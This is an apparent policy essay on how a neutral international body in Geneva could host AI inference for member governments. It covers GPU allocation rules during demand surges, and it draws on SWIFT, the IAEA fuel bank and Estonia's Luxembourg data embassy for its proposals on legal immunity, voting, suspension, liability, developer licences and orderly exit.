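A margin that is enough 99% of the time still falls short for about 88 hours a year. In a shared service, one country's surge in demand can slow the service for everyone else, whereas a country with its own service is affected only by its own peaks. Members need to know what service they will get in those hours before they give up their own machines.

Suppose an outbreak raises one country's demand to 3,000 GPUs while the other nine need 1,150 each. Together they need 13,350, but the host has 12,210. The table compares three possible rules.

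| Rule | Country with the outbreak gets | Each other country gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everyone by the same percentage | 2,744 | 1,052 |
| Guarantee each country 1,221, then share out what is left over | 1,860 | 1,150 |
| Serve the emergency first | 3,000 | 1,023 |

The first rule rewards a country for sending unnecessary requests to inflate its apparent demand, although the rule seems fair. The second removes that incentive for any country whose demand is within its guarantee, but gives the country with the outbreak 62% of what it needs. The third helps most where the need is greatest, as long as someone other than the country concerned decides what counts as an emergency. A host could combine the second and third rules by guaranteeing each member somewhat fewer than 1,221 GPUs and reserving the rest for emergencies that a majority of members recognise.

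Existing services have simpler rules. Public AI gives each user a budget and limits how fast they can send requests. Members of the Inference Cooperative pay what they can afford, starting at $5 a month, and all receive the same $15 of credit. This works only if enough members pay more than $5 or leave credit unused. Members can buy more credit and vote on prices, which the cooperative expects to change as usage grows. Equal allowances make sense for individuals, but among countries they would give Iceland as much as India. If countries could buy extra capacity during a shortage, the richest would be served first.

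The host can also reduce demand before it has to refuse anyone. It could charge less for work that can wait until night, such as translating an archive, and pause that work when demand rises. It could also send simple questions to a smaller open-weight model on ordinary processors, as long as it labeled each answer with the model that produced it. An official who needed the larger model could then choose to wait for it.

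## Legal status and control: SWIFT, the IAEA fuel bank and Estonia's data embassy

When the Geneva body from the earlier examples runs short of GPUs, someone has to decide whose work counts as an emergency. The decision-maker needs legal authority and some protection from governments that dislike the decision. Three arrangements in other fields involve things that states depend on but do not fully control. SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Estonia stores copies of its government's data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg.

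| Question | SWIFT | IAEA fuel bank | Estonia's data embassy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | About 2,400 financial institutions | The IAEA | Estonia owns the equipment and data, and rents the room from Luxembourg |
| Whose law binds it? | Belgian and EU law | The IAEA's rules and its agreement with Kazakhstan | A treaty, international and EU law, and Luxembourg law where these leave gaps |
| Whom can it refuse? | Institutions that EU sanctions name | States that can get fuel elsewhere or do not meet the conditions | Everyone except Estonia |
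| Who pays? | Its users | Donors, for the first ten years | Estonia |
| What happened under pressure? | It cut off Iranian and Russian banks | No state appears to have drawn on it | No public dispute appears to have tested it |

### What neutrality means at SWIFT

SWIFT transmits messages but does not transfer money. When a Brazilian company pays a Japanese supplier, SWIFT can carry the instruction from one bank to the other, and the banks settle the payment themselves. The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) counts about 11,800 users in more than 200 countries. They sent an average of 47.6 million messages a day in 2023.

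SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by financial institutions. The more a country's institutions use the service, the more shares they hold. According to SWIFT, the six countries with the most shares may each propose two of the 25 directors, and the next ten may propose one each. The other countries, more than 180, share at most three seats.

The central banks of the G10, a group of rich economies, oversee SWIFT under Belgian leadership. A wider forum, set up in 2012, also includes the central banks of China, India and Russia, among others. The overseers long relied on persuasion. *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (Versluys, 2025) describes a Belgian law, due to take effect in early 2026, that makes the overseers' requirements enforceable and gives Belgium's central bank stronger powers. Oversight remains international, but Belgium, where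 SWIFT has its headquarters, has the power to enforce it.

SWIFT calls itself neutral and says it has no authority to decide sanctions. In 2014 it refused to disconnect Russian or Israeli banks on its own initiative, according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It "Has No Authority" To Unplug Russia Or Israel*. But as a Belgian company it must follow EU law. In March 2012 an EU regulation required it to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. Many of them regained access in January 2016, after the EU took them off its list. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, SWIFT (2022) announced that it had cut off seven Russian and three Belarusian institutions under new EU rules.

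The list of Russian banks cut off from SWIFT has kept growing. BlackSeaNews (2026) reported in July that the EU was cutting off 32 more, and in November the European Commission proposed adding about 60, according to nra.lv's *Brisele grib atslēgt 60 Krievijas bankas no SWIFT* (2026). The July package also lets the EU ban transactions with a country that hosts cryptocurrency platforms used to evade its sanctions. According to InternetUA's *ЄС може відключати від SWIFT країни, через які Росія обходить санкції* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said such a ban would in effect exclude the whole country from SWIFT. The EU had not yet used this measure.

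The one exception is SWIFT's renewed suspension of some Iranian banks in November 2018, just after the United States reimposed its own sanctions on Iran. SWIFT's account cites only the "stability and integrity" of the financial system, not an EU regulation. If a neutral host's charter allowed suspensions on such broad grounds, a powerful government could press for one without issuing a legal order.

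SWIFT is therefore neutral in that it doesn't choose which countries to punish, but the EU can make that choice for it. Russia's place in the oversight forum did not keep Russian banks connected. A cooperative under Swiss law would have a similar weakness, since Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022.

Obeying sanctions can also provoke retaliation. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors around the world, had to freeze Russian assets. Saffer (2025) reports that Russia responded by freezing assets belonging to Euroclear's clients. If the Geneva body excluded a member that housed one of its backup sites, it could lose the site, leaving the other members with less capacity.

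### American access to SWIFT's records

SWIFT also kept message records at an operating centre in the United States, where American law applied to them. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena records from that centre for counterterrorism investigations. According to SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, the centre had to comply.

At the start of 2010, SWIFT changed its network so that messages within Europe stayed in its European centres. The US Treasury then lost a significant volume of the data it received, according to a Commission proposal on EU Monitor (2010). By August, an EU-US agreement was in force, allowing the Treasury to request data stored in Europe. Its initial term was five years, and it now renews annually unless one side objects, according to EU Monitor. The agreement excludes payments within the euro payments area and lets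 people ask for wrong data to be corrected.

Moving the records changed the terms of American access but did not end it. A backup site in the United States would expose whatever a neutral host stored there to American subpoenas. If the Geneva body kept only the minimal log proposed earlier, a subpoena could reveal how many requests each ministry sent per day, but not their content.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

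Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. The plants that produce it could also produce material for bombs, so other governments worry when a country builds one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that helped establish the fuel bank, argues that without a backup supply, states might feel driven to build their own enrichment plants.

The IAEA's board authorised the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July. The two sides signed a host-state agreement in August 2015, and the storage building opened in August 2017. The IAEA planned a stock of up to 90 tonnes, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years.

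NS Energy reports that NTI, the United States, the EU, the UAE, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan voluntarily contributed $150 million to cover the fuel bank's first ten years of operation. Kazakhstan also contributed in kind, according to The Astana Times. Donations suit a stock of fuel, which is bought once and then guarded, but they would cover little of the cost of a computing service. Spread over ten years, $150 million would rent about 725 GPUs at the price in Public AI's launch plan. That is 6% of the number that the ten countries in the earlier pooling example would need, so a shared host would have to charge its users.

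According to its text on zakonpravo.kz, the host-state agreement draws on an older treaty about the IAEA's privileges and immunities, which Kazakhstan had already joined. An AI host set up inside an existing international organisation could save some negotiation in the same way. Kazakhstan is responsible for the bank's safety and security. Because the country is landlocked, the IAEA also needed a transit agreement with Russia. The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* quotes the agency thanking both Russia and China for their cooperation.

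According to the IAEA, a member state can ask for fuel from the bank only if it cannot get any on the market, from another state or by other means. It also needs an agreement that opens its nuclear material to the agency's inspectors, and it pays the market price. Thomas Countryman, an American official quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*, said the bank "is not the first place you go to for nuclear fuel".

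The IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational* describes how the agency keeps the uranium ready to ship, partly by regularly recertifying the sixty cylinders that hold it. No state appears to have drawn on the bank, so nobody knows whether the neighbouring countries would let a shipment through during a dispute. The IAEA also lists other reserves in Russia and the United States, and a British guarantee of enrichment services.

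### Why fuel can be stockpiled and inference cannot

Computing time can't be stored like the uranium in the IAEA fuel bank, which will still make fuel in ten years. A host also can't answer questions that officials have not yet asked. If it left 100 GPUs idle for a year, it would lose 876,000 GPU-hours and could use none of them in a later crisis.

A host can store what it needs to produce answers, such as chips, spare parts, encrypted weights and an open-weight model to fall back on. It can also do predictable work early. A ministry that feared a shutdown could translate its archive or search its software for flaws in advance and keep the results, but it could not analyse an epidemic that has not yet begun.

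A developer that supplies weights to a reserve also risks more than a uranium supplier, and the reserve protects its users for less time. A reactor uses up its fuel, and a state cannot copy the uranium it receives. Running a model leaves its weights intact, so a state that obtained a readable copy could run and copy it indefinitely. The reserve becomes less useful each year as better models appear elsewhere.

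### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

Estonia's data embassy is a room of servers in Luxembourg that would keep the Estonian government and its main public services running if an attack wiped out the servers at home (Euronews, 2019). Estonia could have argued that the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, already covered the room. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first country to test that argument in court. It negotiated a separate treaty with Luxembourg, which the two prime ministers signed in June 2017. The text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill Luxembourg's government sent to parliament for approval.

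| Subject | What the treaty promises | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval | The treaty presumes approval in a fire or other dangerous emergency |
| Equipment and licences | Immunity from every form of legal process | The immunity covers what Estonia owns, so rented machines might not qualify |
| Data | Inviolability, as Estonian state archives | Theft over the network, and any copies elsewhere |
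| Communications | The same treatment as an embassy's, with free use of encryption | Lines can still fail, though Estonia gets the same priority as embassies |
| Staff | Nothing | A court could summon a technician, or the police could arrest one |

Luxembourg's government told parliament that Estonia's data centre there is not legally an embassy, and Luxembourg's law still applies where international and EU law leave gaps. The treaty grants Estonia less than Siim Sikkut, the country's chief information officer at the time, suggested when he told Euronews that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction".

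Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, for example because another state has occupied Estonia, it must protect them as it protects its own archives until a legal representative appears. Three arbitrators settle any dispute that the two governments cannot resolve, and their decision is final.

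The treaty restrains Luxembourg but not Estonia's foreign suppliers. If Estonia had been running Fable 5 in that room in June 2026, the Luxembourg police could not have entered, but Anthropic would still have had to withdraw the model. The immunity might also worry a developer, because if Estonia broke its licence and kept using the model, the developer could not ask a Luxembourg court to seize the servers.

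Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator applied the idea to AI in a draft Global AI Hub Law, which it published for consultation in April 2025. Under that draft, Saudi Arabia could agree to let a foreign state's law govern data in a Saudi data centre, and some sites would have immunities like an embassy's. An interested government would need to check whether the law has passed and in what form. Like the Estonian treaty, the law could limit only the host country's power, so the US government could still restrict the chips and the models.

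### What proposals for international AI bodies say about running models

Most plans for international AI bodies are about training models or regulating the companies that train them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes several institutions, two of which are relevant to hosting. The first, an International AI Agency, would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy, but it would not run models for users. The second, a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies, would train frontier models together.

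Belfield describes two ways for the partnership's members to use its models. They could send requests to a central service, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that supplies power stations, and suggests that the agency monitor the licensed organisations for unauthorised copying. This would be harder than the comparison suggests, because inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a file.

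The central service would be shared but not neutral. Its machines would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, but expects the US government to decide after consulting its allies, since any of those voting rules could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies that disagreed could object or withdraw. The licensed organisations would in effect be national hosts.

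*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies train frontier models without relying on the United States or China. The plan covers the machines for training but not for inference. The founding members would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally, release it openly or combine these options. The paper assumes licensing for illustration.

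A companion post, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, gives the economic reason for this focus. It compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries gain most by sharing the large fixed cost of training, and each can then run the model for its own users and keep control of sensitive applications. Sharing inference could also save GPUs, which the comparison leaves out, although rules on keeping data at home would reduce that saving.

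If the blueprint succeeded, a neutral host could get its models from an organisation that its own members controlled, and no foreign developer could withdraw them. It would still need chips, which Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge are in practice American. They also expect members with different interests to find it harder to agree on withholding a model from everyone else. Until such a model exists, a neutral host has to negotiate with today's developers and their governments.

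### Immunity and its limits

The charter terms proposed here for the Geneva body combine parts of the three precedents. The first choice is its legal form. A cooperative like SWIFT is quick to set up but must follow its home country's sanctions. An international organisation created by treaty can obtain immunity from such sanctions, but a treaty takes years to agree. A programme within an existing organisation, like the fuel bank, could use immunities that many states already recognise, though the parent organisation's members would want a say in running it.

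With either of the last two forms, the body would need an agreement with Switzerland. The agreement should protect the premises, weights, keys, logs and equipment, including rented equipment. It should also let the body serve users under Swiss sanctions, unless the UN Security Council has made those sanctions binding on all states. Switzerland might resist this clause, because other governments would blame it when the body served a country they had sanctioned. Without the clause, the body would be no more neutral than SWIFT, which must follow EU sanctions.

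Staff need immunity for their official acts, so that a court cannot order a technician to open a server. The immunity should not cover theft or bribery, and the director should have to waive it when the police have evidence of either. Firefighters must be able to enter without waiting for permission, so the machines should erase their keys as soon as anyone forces the doors.

The developer also needs a remedy that the immunity does not block. The body could agree in advance to binding arbitration, as Estonia and Luxembourg did, and promise to stop running a model if the arbitrators found that the body had broken the licence.

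### Voting

Suppose that one of the thirty members accounts for 30% of the Geneva body's usage, four others account for 10% each, and the remaining 25 account for 1.2% each. The table compares three ways to count votes in that case.

| Rule | Smallest group that can pass a decision | Smallest group that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per member | 16 members, with as little as 19% of usage | 15 members |
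| Votes in proportion to usage | 4 members | 3 members |
| Majorities of both members and usage | 16 members with more than half of usage | 3 members with half of usage |

Under the first rule, small users could set a budget that others would mostly have to pay. The second rule resembles SWIFT's system and would let four members run the body. The third seems best for budgets, new models and changes to the charter, because the largest member could neither pass nor block a decision alone. Three large members could still block a decision together, so the charter should keep last year's budget in force until the members approve a new one.

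A vote among thirty governments is too slow during an outbreak. A committee of five members from different regions could decide within hours who gets priority. Its decision would lapse after 14 days unless the full membership confirmed it. A committee member whose country asked for priority would have to step aside. Restarting the service and approving new software would still require the separate quorum of key holders.

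### Admission and suspension

States know in advance what they have to do to qualify for the fuel bank. The Geneva body could likewise admit any state that paid its share, named an official responsible for each account, and agreed to investigate suspected misuse. Members would then not have to vote on whether a particular government deserved to join. American rules on chips and models might still keep some states out. The body should publish each such exclusion and the rule that caused it, so that other members could see whether the body or the US government had made the decision.

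The charter should list every ground for suspension, and none should be as broad as SWIFT's "stability and integrity". Four seem enough: proven serious misuse, refusal to investigate suspected misuse, six months without payment, and a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The director could block an account for 72 hours while staff investigated an attack, and the committee could extend the block to 30 days. A longer suspension would need both majorities, excluding the vote of the member concerned, who could appeal to three independent arbitrators.

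The body should suspend as little access as possible. If one agency misused its account, the country's hospitals should keep theirs. Even a state that lost access to the closed models could keep using the open-weight ones, since a health ministry might depend on them. SWIFT and Euroclear had to apply sanctions to particular institutions or owners, so suspending some users and not others is practical even in a large network.

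### Liability for harm

Immunity creates a problem for people whom the service harms, because they can't sue the body in an ordinary court. The charter should therefore set up an independent claims panel and a fund to pay its awards. Responsibility could follow control:

- The body pays if its staff leak prompts, load the wrong model or ignore a known fault.
- The developer pays if its software secretly copies prompts, or if it hides a dangerous flaw that it knew about.
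- The ministry pays for decisions that its officials make with the model's help.

The signed record of each answer would help the panel tell these cases apart. If a patient died after a hospital followed a wrong summary, the panel could use the record to check whether the approved model had written it, but not whether a doctor should have noticed the mistake.

The fund could not cover a developer's losses if a frontier model were stolen. If each of the thirty member governments paid in $2 million, the fund would hold $60 million. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, so the fund would cover roughly 5% of that. The governments could guarantee the remainder at about $35 million each, but the developer might lose far more in sales than it had spent on training. A licence would probably have to cap the body's liability, and the developer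 would rely mainly on the security of the site.

### The developer's licence and the exporting state's consent

The licence should state which versions the body receives and how soon after public release. It should set the length of the key lease, such as the 60 days suggested earlier, and require the developer to supply security fixes until the lease ends. Any company that bought the developer would have to honour these terms. The developer would want the right to end the licence early if somebody stole the weights or the body switched off a safeguard.

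The licence would not protect the ministries from an order like that of June 2026, so the body needs the exporting state's consent as well. An ordinary export licence would be weak protection, because American rules normally let the Commerce Department revoke one without notice. An agreement between governments could go further and include these terms:

- It covers all members, staff of any nationality and the backup sites.
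- Washington gives at least 60 days' notice before it restricts a model, unless somebody has stolen the weights or is using the model in an attack that the body has failed to stop.
- Orders name the users they concern, so that the body can keep serving the rest.
- In return, the body accepts American inspectors alongside those of other members, and promises not to pass the weights to anyone else.

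The agreement on SWIFT's records suggests a suitable duration of five years, followed by annual renewal unless one side objects. The 60-day notice period should still apply if Washington decided not to renew. Nobody could force Washington to keep its promise, but breaking it would mean a dispute with thirty governments instead of one company. Belfield expects the United States to want the final say in any joint project, so the notice period would probably be the hardest term to obtain. Washington might accept it first for older models.

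### An orderly exit

A single ministry can leave easily if it has kept its own prompts and answers, as proposed earlier. It would pay its share of contracts already signed and lose its vote on the day it left. If a developer ends its licence, the body has until the lease expires to move users to another model.

Losing the host country would be harder. Estonia's treaty requires 24 months' notice, but the Carnegie researchers estimated that a new data centre takes 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany. If the body waited for Switzerland to give notice before looking for another site, it could be offline for a year or more. It should have a second site from the start, in another country and under a separate host agreement with the same protections.

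If the members dissolve the body, they can sell its buildings and share the proceeds, but they can't sell the weights, which still belong to the developer. Inspectors from the developer and several members should watch the staff erase the weights and destroy the disks that held them. The key-release records, approved hashes and incident reports should go to a public archive, because a court may need to check a model's answer long after the body has closed.
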